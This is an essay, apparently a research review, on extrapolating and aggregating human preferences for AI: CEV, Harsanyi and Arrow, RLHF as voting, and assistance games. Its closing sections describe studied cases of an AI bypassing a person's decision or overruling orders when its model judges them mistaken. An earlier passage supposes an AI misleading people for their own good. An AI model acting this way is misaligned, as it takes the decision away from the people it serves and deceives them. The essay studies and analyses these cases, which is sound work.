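Sobel's simplest objection is that a person's informed views would change over time, so she would have many advisers, who might disagree. Picking the adviser from one moment seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one adviser's preferences against another's.

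Two other objections concern experience. Sobel thought that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can prevent someone from judging another fairly. A woman who has spent forty years in a convent can't then experience a gambler's life as she would have without those years. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Requiring a sane adviser may not help, since perhaps nobody could both stay sane and remain similar enough to the original person to speak for her.

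Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to a far better existence might decide the ordinary person would be better off dead. People might judge their own lives the same way after a severe brain injury, by comparing them with their lives before it.

In his comments on the article, Yudkowsky denied that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He wants it to use his present values to judge the experiences he might have. This seems right for heroin, but the same rule would let a woman who doesn't want children dismiss the love she would feel for a child.

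Yudkowsky traced the last objection to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current situation, with losses typically weighing 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains. This habit already leads to circular preferences, so an AI would have to replace it with consistent scores for outcomes before it could extrapolate anyone. An adviser with such scores and an accurate model of the original person would see that many possible improvements would delight her, rather than seeing her life as a terrible loss.

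Rosati had two objections of her own, which Norlin (1995) summarised in a review. The first concerns a woman whose tactless remarks hurt her friends. An adviser who understands that hurt must be able to feel for the friends, but if the woman lacks this sympathy, she may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Each life requires a particular character, and an adviser who could take on both might have no character of their own on which to base a preference between them.

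Norlin thought this showed that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also noted that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options, so they might not apply to a version of the woman who knew everything she was capable of knowing. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replied to Rosati that people's ideals about what kind of person to be can count as part of what motivates them.

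CEV uses these ideals in its third step. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she has a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself. If she has no such wish, an AI that adds sympathy to its model of her is using its own idea of a better person. But the AI may not be able to add only knowledge to the model if she can't understand her friends' feelings without coming to share them.

Muehlhauser and his co-author point out that these philosophers need a definition of what is good for a person that is right in every case, whereas CEV only needs to find out what people value accurately enough to produce a good outcome. They suggest adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would model several versions of the same person, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and let them vote and make trades, as in a parliament.

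A parliament could combine many members' views without requiring any member to forget a life, but none would have lived every life, so some would misjudge lives they had never tried. If most paths drove the person mad, choosing members at random would produce a mad parliament. The parliament might still decide that the real person would be better off dead. One reader asked why a parliament should be acceptable for settling disagreements within a person when people do not accept one as a final solution to disagreements with each other.

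### Whether people have a utility function at all

All these proposals assume that a person has fairly definite wants for the AI to start from. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, disputes this and argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values when they need to make a decision. Treating these preferences as a fixed reward function assumes that they never change, cover every possible comparison, and don't depend on context or on what other people do. If the paper is right, an AI that extrapolates someone's answer to a new question is partly creating that answer.

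The assumption that preferences are complete can fail in an ordinary choice. Suppose a man is deciding whether to stay near his parents or take a job abroad. He might value staying at anything from 4 to 9 and the job at anything from 5 to 7, and so prefer neither. If a pay rise adds 0.6 to the job's value, the ranges still overlap and he still has no preference. An AI that uses the midpoints would score staying at 6.5 and the job at 6 before the pay rise and 6.6 after it, so it would conclude that the pay rise should make him leave.

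*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions such ranges as an alternative to single numbers. An AI could still extrapolate from them. For example, it could reject a third option worth between 1 and 3, because that is worse than both of the others. New information might also narrow the man's ranges until one option was clearly better. If they still overlapped after every correction, the AI would have no basis for choosing on his behalf. The objection counts more against using a single utility function than against extrapolation itself.

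Yudkowsky also wrote that an accurate model of how a person makes decisions would be "highly messy", and that neither adding infinite knowledge nor running the model forward would be enough to get a coherent utility function out of it. But he thinks any rational agent needs one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an agent can be rational without preferences that fit into a single ranking. On their view, an AI that made the man's preferences fit into one would not be correcting a mistake.

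Joel Leibo and colleagues go further in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which describes people as choosing by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this. The answers come from their culture and vary with the setting. For example, a man may tease his brother at home and speak solemnly at a funeral without using the same set of scores to make both choices. A second paper, from 2025, rejects the assumption that rational people would converge on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions.

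If morality is particular and cultural in this way, extrapolation may leave out the setting that gave a person's values their content. Murphy (1999) quotes a similar point from Sobel, that the limitations these theories remove help shape how people value things. For example, a person who could never be wrong and had unlimited time might see little point in courage.

But people also criticise the customs they grew up with, and sometimes reject them after learning more. Yudkowsky gave slavery as an example of a practice that once seemed normal and harmless, and wanted CEV to extrapolate moral change of this kind. Leibo and colleagues could explain the same history as one set of customs replacing another. Both accounts fit the fact that most people now reject slavery, but only Yudkowsky's implies that an AI could have predicted this from the minds of people who accepted slavery.

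### Proposals from 2026 that extrapolate less

Several recent proposals keep the idea that AI should serve something better than people's present choices, but don't try to work out everything people would want. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI systems should, at a minimum, competently help people reach their goals while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above this minimum, systems should adapt to people's different values.

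Kazeev and Phan argue that accuracy and competence are already built into CEV's "knew more" and "thought faster", and that developers can test for both today. But CEV doesn't guarantee honesty. A patient who is too optimistic about a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it, so an AI that follows CEV might conclude that people would, on reflection, want it to mislead them. Kazeev and Phan would forbid the AI from misleading people, whatever the extrapolation showed.

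Their standard still requires inferring what people want. The user's goal determines what counts as competent help, so a system that mistakes a habit for a goal will competently support the habit. They also call for systems that learn what people would prefer if accurately informed about the consequences, which is the first step of extrapolation.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) sets a weaker requirement for beliefs. An AI must not, on average, increase the factual errors that shape people's preferences, and it may reduce them where there is reliable evidence. For forecasts, the paper suggests measuring error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If a student gives a 90% chance to something that does not happen, her error is 0.81. If talking to the AI had first lowered her estimate to 40%, her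 error would have been 0.16. The paper cites earlier work by the same researchers, which found that some students' preferences about education rested on false beliefs and changed when the students learned the facts. Unlike CEV, this approach corrects the beliefs of the real person, who can then say what she wants.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI should support human flourishing, and their proposal does not assume that people's ideas of flourishing would extrapolate to a coherent endpoint. People could authorise an AI to help align their immediate actions with their higher goals. For example, Fred could ask for help with his hatred, and the AI would not have to decide on his behalf whether he would be better without it. But this approach could not help someone who would want such help only after a change he has not yet made, and CEV was meant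 to cover those cases too.

### What CEV does when extrapolations diverge

When extrapolations diverge, the first step in CEV is to leave options open. Yudkowsky also thought that a person's distant selves should have more power to prevent things than to demand them. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that these selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

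Some defenders of CEV accept that small differences in the procedure could lead to very different futures. One wrote that choosing randomly among honest versions of it would still lead to a pretty good outcome. This is plausible if the versions differ mainly in which good future they lead to, but not if they all share a mistake about what people want.

Leaving options open doesn't protect people from a mistake that all the extrapolations share, because the AI will see little divergence. If it has wrongly recorded the woman's Sunday habit as a want, it can extrapolate her along a thousand paths and find her phoning her sister on most of them. Yudkowsky's measure of spread would then be low despite the error. To discover the error, the AI would have to extrapolate from the other model as well.

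The other reply in CEV is that people's own wishes should govern the procedure, so the AI has to determine whether Fred wants his hatred included. The AI can apply the same test to the rules of extrapolation, such as how far to extrapolate and which experiences to add. Yudkowsky would let versions of people extrapolated a medium distance decide whether to trust versions extrapolated too far for anyone to understand.

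The AI still needs an initial procedure for working out what people would say about these rules. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standards. He was willing to accept any of them if it led to a good place to live. However, a procedure can come out best by its own standards because of an error in the model. If the AI has treated Fred's principle as a mere slogan, it will question a modelled Fred who lacks the principle, and that Fred will probably want his hatred included.

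## Combining the inferred utilities of many people

Once an AI has extrapolated people one by one, it has billions of conflicting volitions. It could carry out each person's volition separately. Yudkowsky thought humanity might eventually choose this, but he rejected it as a starting point because nobody could undo it. The programmers would have to set the boundaries between people's shares of the world, and no individual volition could later change them. Individuals who each control only their own share also could not create a collective procedure, whereas a collective procedure could hand power to individuals. He also worried that an AI extrapolating a six-month-old alone might develop it into something other than an adult human, because nothing in the infant's mind aims at becoming one.

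CEV therefore needs a rule for combining volitions. The obvious rule is to add up everyone's utilities, and the economist John Harsanyi proved that any rule satisfying a few mild-looking conditions must do this.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi set out his approach in two papers, from 1953 and 1955. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, they opened the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty. The theorem in the 1955 paper has three premises. Every person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. So do the preferences of whoever chooses for the group, which here is the AI. And whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the AI is indifferent too. The conclusion, as Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states it, is that the AI's utility function must be a weighted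 sum of the individual ones, plus a constant:

U(AI) = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + constant.

If the AI also prefers any lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

The proof starts from the third premise, which implies that the AI's score for a lottery can depend only on people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the AI's score is the average of its two scores. The AI's score must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant, because no other function preserves these averages for every possible toss.

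In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Alex Mennen warned that if an AI combines people's utilities by any rule other than adding them, it can pick an option that everyone considers worse than another available one. For example, suppose two sisters are going on holiday together. One values the sea at 1 and the mountains at 0, the other values them the opposite way, and both value a city trip at 0.4. An AI scores each holiday by the utility of the less happy sister and maximises its expected score. It gives the city a score of 0.4 and a coin toss between the sea and the mountains a score of 0, because one sister gets a utility of 0 whichever way the coin lands. The AI therefore picks the city, although both sisters would prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5.

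Each premise is open to dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people's preferences fit a single utility function. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise about whoever chooses for the group. If two patients need the same kidney, the equally weighted sum of their expected utilities is the same whether one of them is given it outright or a coin toss decides, but many people think the toss is fairer. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that the patients want fair treatment, so it belongs in their utilities.

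The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Two rivals may both want to duel because each is 90% sure of winning, but their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. CEV handles this case better than ordinary politics because it corrects people's beliefs before it combines their wishes.

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but called Harsanyi's result a representation theorem with little ethical importance. According to a comment on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, Sen objected that Harsanyi never connected von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with well-being. This utility is inferred from choices between gambles, so it reflects both how much people want things and how they feel about risk. Two shoppers might both feel that tea is halfway between water and coffee, but the more cautious one will demand better odds of getting coffee rather than water before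 she gives up a guaranteed tea, so her utility for tea will be higher.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, partly answer Sen. They start from a ranking of risk-free outcomes by the sum of people's utilities, and prove that anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum. This gives the theorem ethical content for someone who already accepts such a ranking, but does not determine the weights.

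### Why choices do not fix the weights

Doubling all of one person's utilities doesn't change her choices, but it doubles her influence on the total. So giving everyone a weight of 1 has no definite meaning until the AI has put people's utilities on a common scale. A rule for doing this is called a *normalisation*.

An AI that infers utilities with the noisy-choice rule may normalise them without anyone intending it. Suppose it sets b to 1 for everyone. If one woman picks coffee over tea 99% of the time and another does so 73% of the time, the AI infers that the utilities of coffee and tea differ by 4.6 units for the first woman and 1 unit for the second. When the AI adds up their utilities, the first woman's preference for coffee counts more than four times as much as the second's. The first woman may care more about the choice, or she may only be less distracted when she orders.

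Two common normalisations can also lead to different choices. Ruth and Omar have to agree on one of four uses for a shared room, A to D. The table shows their utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, then the totals when the AI rescales those utilities to have equal ranges and when it rescales them to have equal variance.

| Option | Ruth | Omar | Total, equal ranges | Total, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
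| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI gives each person's utilities the same range, each person's best option is one unit above their worst, and B wins. If it equalizes the variance instead, it divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, about 0.42 for Ruth and 0.5 for Omar. This scales up Ruth's utilities more than Omar's, so A wins.

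Scaling everyone's utilities to equal ranges treats the difference between best and worst as equally important to everyone. Scaling to equal variance does the same for the typical spread among the options, which gives more weight to Ruth because she is nearly indifferent between three of the four. Under either rule, someone who cares passionately about the room has no more influence than someone who hardly cares. This protects people from *utility monsters*, hypothetical beings who gain so much from whatever they get that maximizing a plain sum of utilities would give them everything, but it also discards real differences in how much people care.

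Both rules depend on which options the AI lists. Suppose it adds an option E, worth −9 to Omar and 0 to Ruth. Omar's range grows from 1 to 10, so the equal-range rule divides his utilities by 10, and A now beats B by 1.0 to 0.2, although nobody would choose E. The equal-variance rule is also sensitive to duplicates. If the AI lists two versions of A that differ only in wall colour, Ruth's standard deviation rises, and B wins by 2.25 to 2.11. CEV would have to list possible futures for humanity, and the most extreme of these would set everyone's range, even though behaviour provides the least evidence about them.

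The philosopher John Broome accepts that the comparison is a moral judgement. Nebel explains that Broome thinks when we decide whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we thereby decide which benefit is greater. This may describe what people do correctly, but an AI that follows it needs someone's judgements about whose benefits count for more. Those judgements would be a normative assumption on top of the ones that separate wants from mistakes.

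### Looking for a common unit

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a scale that doesn't depend on such judgements. They call people's utilities comparable if there is a common unit, a change to the world that always adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Money would be such a unit if an extra pound always added the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever else they had. A shift in the probabilities of a lottery can also serve as the unit.

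For Ruth and Omar, one possible unit is replacing D with an even chance of A or C, which adds 0.5 to each person's utility. If the AI counts this as an equal gain for both, it keeps the equal-range numbers and chooses B. Another possible unit is replacing D with B, which adds 0.1 to Ruth's utility and 1 to Omar's. If the AI counts this as an equal gain instead, it has to multiply Ruth's utilities by ten, and it chooses A, which totals 10 to B's 2.

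A third possibility is to measure gains from the worst option and treat equal percentage gains as equal. Maximising the sum of utilities on that scale is the same as maximising the product of people's expected utilities, a rule named after John Nash. For Ruth and Omar, the product is highest with a lottery that gives A a 44% chance and B a 56% chance.

Caradonna and Raines prove that once people's utilities share a unit, a planner has to add them up if the planner uses only differences measured in that unit, respects unanimous preferences, treats people alike, and compares two options without regard to any others. If people choose between lotteries as von Neumann and Morgenstern described, and their preferences are varied enough, the only scales that allow this produce weighted sums, Nash's product, or mixtures of the two.

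This excludes most of the scales an AI might invent, but it doesn't determine which of the rest to use. Caradonna and Raines say that this choice must be based on economic or normative considerations, and they don't claim that their units measure what people feel. They do not discuss equal variance. A common unit also exists only if there is some change that everyone would welcome, and there may be none among billions of people with wishes about each other's lives.

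Money can fail as a common unit for comparing people's utilities, even though their spending is easy to observe. In one of the paper's examples, three households face either of two taxes that would raise the same revenue. Their total loss is smaller under one tax when measured in money at fixed reference prices, but smaller under the other when measured in a true common unit.

### Arrow's theorem

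An AI could try to avoid comparing people's utilities by using only their rankings. Suppose three people rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that every other voting rule based on rankings has some comparable defect. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

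- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

The theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. Utilities contain more information, but Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if each person's utilities have their own arbitrary scale. Measuring everyone's utilities in a common unit removes the impossibility, because adding them then gives a consistent ranking and meets all three conditions.

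Normalising separately for each person does not fully escape Arrow's problem. Option E reversed the choice between A and B even though neither Ruth nor Omar had changed their mind about either, so normalising to equal ranges violates the second condition, as does normalising to equal variance. Some people may find this acceptable. Arrow himself said of utilities, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add."

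### Ten per cent against sixty

Yudkowsky's original rule for CEV was looser than a sum. It took into account the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who held them. He wrote that a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60%.

Adding utilities can give the same result. If 60 people in every hundred would each gain 1 unit from a change and 10 would each lose 7, the total is 60 − 70 = −10, so the AI leaves things as they are. But a sum doesn't reflect muddle, and it nearly always favours one option. For Ruth and Omar, the totals are 1.1 for B and 1.0 for A, so an AI using the sum would choose B, while CEV would leave the choice open. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

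This caution can lead an AI to reject proposals that would together benefit everyone. Suppose one proposal gives half of humanity 3 units of utility each and takes 1 unit from each person in the other half, and another does the same with the halves swapped. If opposition from half of humanity is enough to block a proposal, an AI that considers the two separately rejects both, although together they would give everyone a net gain of 2 units.

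Yudkowsky gave no formula for how much agreement is enough. If the AI requires a lot of agreement, a small minority who think death is good for people could stop it from curing ageing. If it requires too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%.

When Yudkowsky revised the essay two days later, he moved this coherence rule from the initial design to his sketch of a pleasant world because he had realised it could make the design too hard to replace. If every change needs a compromise, then so does a proposal to stop compromising, and people might never agree on a large improvement to what the programmers had built. He now thought that a strong enough win might need to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. He would still allow the rule in the initial design only if it did not cause this problem. CEV still acts only where wishes cohere, but this change left it without a settled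 way to measure coherence.

### Errors that many people share

If a strong win can change everything, the accuracy of the AI's count matters a great deal. Errors that come from a false assumption about everyone don't cancel out across billions of people the way independent errors in individual models do.

In the earlier snack example, an AI that overlooks the man's impatience calculates that he would lose 1 unit by giving up the snack, when he would really gain 4. Suppose that a million people have the same wants and impatience, and the AI's estimate for each person also includes an independent error of about 3 units.

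The independent errors add up to only about 3,000 units, because their total grows with the square root of the number of people. The error from impatience grows in proportion to the number of people and reaches 5 million units. The AI therefore infers a total loss of about 1 million units, give or take a few thousand, when people would actually gain 4 million. It would have recognised that an estimate for one person might have the wrong sign, but with a million people it is practically certain that the total is a loss.

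The coherence rule would not reveal this mistake, because the AI would infer nearly the same clear wish for a million people. Harsanyi's unanimity condition could even require the AI to act on the mistake, since the AI can apply the condition only to its models of people. Testing how a few dozen people choose when both rewards are a month away would do more to expose the impatience missing from those models than watching another million people choose their afternoon snacks.

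### The voting rule inside AI training

AI developers already combine many people's preferences when they train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a program uses the noisy-choice rule to fit a single reward function to all their comparisons. The language model then learns to give responses that score well on this function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this process as an election.

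With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, RLHF ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses as A, B, C and the other 40% rank them as B, C, A. A scores 60%, because 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. B scores 70%, because 40% prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. B therefore wins as a compromise, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Critics of the Borda count say it favours bland options over ones that some people love and others hate.

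Near-duplicate responses can change the result. If the sample contains three more paraphrases of A, A scores 54% and B scores 52%, so A wins even though nobody's views have changed. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. They proved that this keeps the rewards stable when someone adds a near-duplicate, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

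Real programs cannot score every response separately, so their reward functions use one formula for all responses. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the formula that best fits all the comparisons together can still contradict a unanimous preference, ranking one response above another that everyone prefers. Their theorem covers formulas that add up weighted features of a response, and later work extended it to more flexible ones. An AI pursuing CEV would also have to generalise from the choices it has seen, so it could violate Harsanyi's third premise without anyone having decided to reject it.

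Pooled comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose b is 1 and 60% of all the choices between X and Y are for X. Everyone may prefer X by 0.4 units, or 70% of people may prefer X by 1.8 units while 30% prefer Y by 10. X has the higher total utility in the first population, and Y in the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person, instead of one, can be enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild conditions. An AI that models each person separately would have this information, but many existing records contain very little about each person.

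Paul Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this missing information can lower average utility. They assumed utilities between 0 and 1 and divided the best achievable average utility by the average a rule obtains. For RLHF without the usual limit on how far training can change the model, the worst-case ratio is at least about b and at most a constant multiple of b² when b is large. The problem grows as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

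With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a worst case better than about half of b. A method called a *maximal lottery* reaches this limit. It picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it in a majority contest on average. In the circular example with three voters, it gives each option a one-third chance.

When training optimises a model strongly for reward, small differences in the reward function's scores can become large differences in how often the model gives each response. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that this can magnify majority views and biases in the data and make responses less varied.

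### Copies and pretences

Duplicates can distort the count of people as well as the count of responses. In Wei Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Dr Evil learns in 2045 that a rival group will launch CEV in a week. CEV is supposed to weigh all humans equally, so he scans his brain and makes a trillion copies, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1% of the weight. He has room for only a few hundred uncompressed copies, but they are nearly identical, so he can compress them to fit. In case the AI ignores exact duplicates, he gives each copy one unique experience before compressing it.

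One reader considered counting only people who were alive on an earlier date, such as 2000, but pointed out that this rewards groups whose populations grew during the previous century and that it is unclear how far back to go. Someone else proposed including every human who could have existed, but then the AI would need a definition of "human" that covers all possible minds, and whoever wrote it could influence the result. Ignoring population changes that people make in order to influence CEV would exclude Dr Evil, but not a scientist who, with no thought of CEV, copies himself a trillion times to work on a problem and is halfway through when the AI starts counting.

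An AI could also give less weight to people who have many near-duplicates, as Procaccia and colleagues do with responses. Dr Evil's copies would then share roughly one person's weight. But people who grew up in the same culture may resemble each other too, and it seems unfair for them to lose influence because they agree. Yudkowsky proposed starting with the billions of people alive today and giving the programmers no extra weight. Those people's extrapolated volitions would then determine whether to include others, such as chimpanzees.

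People could also gain influence by acting so that the AI misreads them. Under equal variance, Ruth's favourite, A, beats B by 2.38 to 2.24. Suppose Omar learns that the AI is watching and spends a few months acting as if C were worth nothing to him. The AI then infers utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 0 for him. These have a smaller standard deviation, so the normalisation increases his score for B, and B wins by 2.55 to 2.38.

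Ordinary inference methods assume that a person acts to get what she wants, not to influence whoever is watching, so they would mistake Omar's pretence for sincere behaviour. An AI with a complete and accurate model of his mind would detect the pretence, but one that could observe only his behaviour would have to consider pretence as another possible explanation for everything he does.

Under a *strategyproof* rule, nobody can get a better result by misrepresenting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) analyses two strategyproof ways to decide a series of questions. An AI can settle each question by a vote that records only which side people favour, or it can let a randomly chosen person decide. People gain nothing by exaggerating under either method, because neither uses the strength of their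 preferences.

For the same reason, both methods can fail in the case Yudkowsky had in mind. If 60 people would each gain 1 unit and 10 would each lose 7, a majority vote approves the change, and a person chosen at random from those 70 approves it six times out of seven, although it lowers the total by 10 units. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, letting a random person decide loses almost all of the achievable total. CEV's designers would therefore have to weigh the benefit of counting strong wishes against the incentive to fake them.

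### Tests on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared several rules using people's real choices about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems and language model responses. They estimated each participant's utilities from that participant's own choices, then calculated how much better or worse off the person would be under each rule than if the AI had chosen at random between the options in each comparison.

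Some of the 2,387 people in the language-model data would have been worse off than with random choices, whether the AI maximised total utility, used RLHF or reproduced the choices of randomly selected people. Across the four datasets, reproducing randomly selected people's choices lost only a limited share of the best possible total, because no dataset had a small group with very strong preferences opposed by a large majority with weak ones. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which option was better and differed in how strongly they felt.

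Wojtowicz and colleagues then added a floor, so that the AI maximised total utility without letting anyone's utility fall below a set level. This is mathematically equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Setting a floor is therefore another way to choose Harsanyi's weights, although someone has to decide its level. In the language-model data, higher floors reduced the average benefit, and most of the reduction came from keeping a few people above the floor.

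These results depend on the inferred utilities. The researchers used the noisy-choice rule, so a participant who chose consistently would appear to care more than one who hesitated. They also assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate if those features leave out something people care about. The floor has the same weakness, because an AI that misunderstands what someone wants may calculate that she is above the floor when she is far below it.

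## Acting while several models of a person remain possible

An AI can act without first settling on one model of a person. It can keep every model that fits the person's behaviour and look for a plan that takes all of them into account.

Suppose a man inherited a cottage from his parents and never goes there. An AI that manages his affairs is considering selling it. In model 1 he has no interest in the cottage, and a sale is worth 10 to him. In model 2 he treasures it, and a sale is worth −200. Renting it out for a year is worth 4 in either model. The AI could also ask him first. The bother of being asked is worth −1 to him, and we assume for now that his answer reveals which model is true. The AI would then sell in model 1 and rent in model 2.

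| Plan | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Expected value if model 2 has a 10% chance | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10 | −200 | −11 | −200 | 204 |
| Rent it out | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Ask first | 9 | 3 | 8.4 | 3 | 1 |

If the AI maximises expected value, its choice depends on its credence p in model 2. Selling is worth 10 − 210p and asking is worth 9 − 6p, so asking beats selling whenever p is above 1/204, or about 0.5%. Asking also beats renting whenever p is below 83%.

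An AI that guards against the worst case ignores p. If it compares the lowest value of each plan, it rents the cottage out without asking, because 4 is better than 3. It could instead compare the plans' regrets. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines a plan's regret over a set of models as its largest regret in any of them. By this measure the AI should ask, because asking leaves the man at most 1 unit worse off than if the AI had known the truth from the start.

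### How a false behavioural model stops the AI asking

The AI calculates p from its behavioural model, which may be false, so the 0.5% threshold may be less cautious than it looks. Suppose the AI starts with even odds and has a record of eight weekends, all of which the man spent elsewhere. Under its model, he would stay away on 90% of weekends if he didn't care about the cottage and on 45% if he treasured it. Each weekend away therefore doubles the odds that he doesn't care. After eight weekends the odds are 256 to 1, which puts p at 0.4%, and the AI sells the cottage without asking.

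In fact he misses his parents and can't face going there. He would stay away on 90% of weekends whether or not he treasured the cottage, so the record is no evidence and p should still be 50%. At 50%, the expected value of selling is −95 and that of asking is 6. The AI's false assumption also made it confident enough not to ask him, though asking would have corrected the assumption.

A small allowance for error would have prevented this. If the AI had started with a 1% credence that he treasures the cottage but avoids it, p would have stayed at about 2% or more no matter how many weekends the AI observed, and the AI would have asked.

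Asking is also less reliable than the example assumes, because his answer is itself behaviour and may not reflect what he cares about. Suppose p starts at 50%, and there is a 5% chance that he would claim not to care when he does. If he says he doesn't care, p falls only to 4.8%. Selling beats renting only when p is below 2.9%, so the AI would rent the cottage out whatever he said.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

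*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats learning what someone wants as a game between a person and a machine. Both are scored by the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does.

This differs from ordinary IRL in two ways. The machine tries to satisfy the person's wants rather than adopt them as its own, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get some for her, not for itself. She also has a reason to teach the machine, because anything it learns will help her later.

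In the paper's example, a woman and a machine make paperclips and staples. She makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The machine would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. An AI that assumes people always act as if nobody were watching would misread a choice like this, which she makes to teach the machine her preferences.

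Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the machine acts alone and has nothing more to learn, its best policy is to maximise the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. This is the expected-value rule, so it has the same weakness as in the cottage example. If the machine is wrong about how people act, it gets the probabilities wrong and may stop learning too early.

Later researchers call games of this kind *assistance games*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sums them up in three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she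 has one. A machine that considers only which function she has will keep looking for it even if she has none.

CEV adds a difficulty, because the game assumes that the person knows her own reward function. The man can tell the AI whether he treasures the cottage today, but he doesn't know what he would want after fifty years of growing up, so the AI can rely only on its model of him to predict that.

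### Overruling people with an incomplete list of wants

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines when a machine would let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide. If the man always judged the sale correctly, letting him decide would be worth 10 − 10p, which is never less than the 10 − 210p from selling at once. If he judges wrongly 5% of the time, letting him decide is worth 9.5 − 19.5p, and the machine expects to do better by bypassing him once p falls below about 0.26%. The AI in the example would still let him decide after eight weekends, but would bypass him after a ninth.

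*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated a longer version of this problem. At each step, a person orders a machine to take one of ten actions. She cares about ten features of the actions and sometimes gives a bad order. The machine infers how much weight she puts on each feature, then either obeys or takes the action it predicts she would like better. When its model was right, it eventually did better than a machine that always obeyed, because it disobeyed only her bad orders.

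When the AI's model left out some of the features that mattered to the person, the AI disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, the man might care about the cottage's price, its upkeep and his memories of it, while the AI's model includes only price and upkeep. If his memories lead him to tell the AI to turn down a good offer, the AI will take the order for a mistake and may overrule him.

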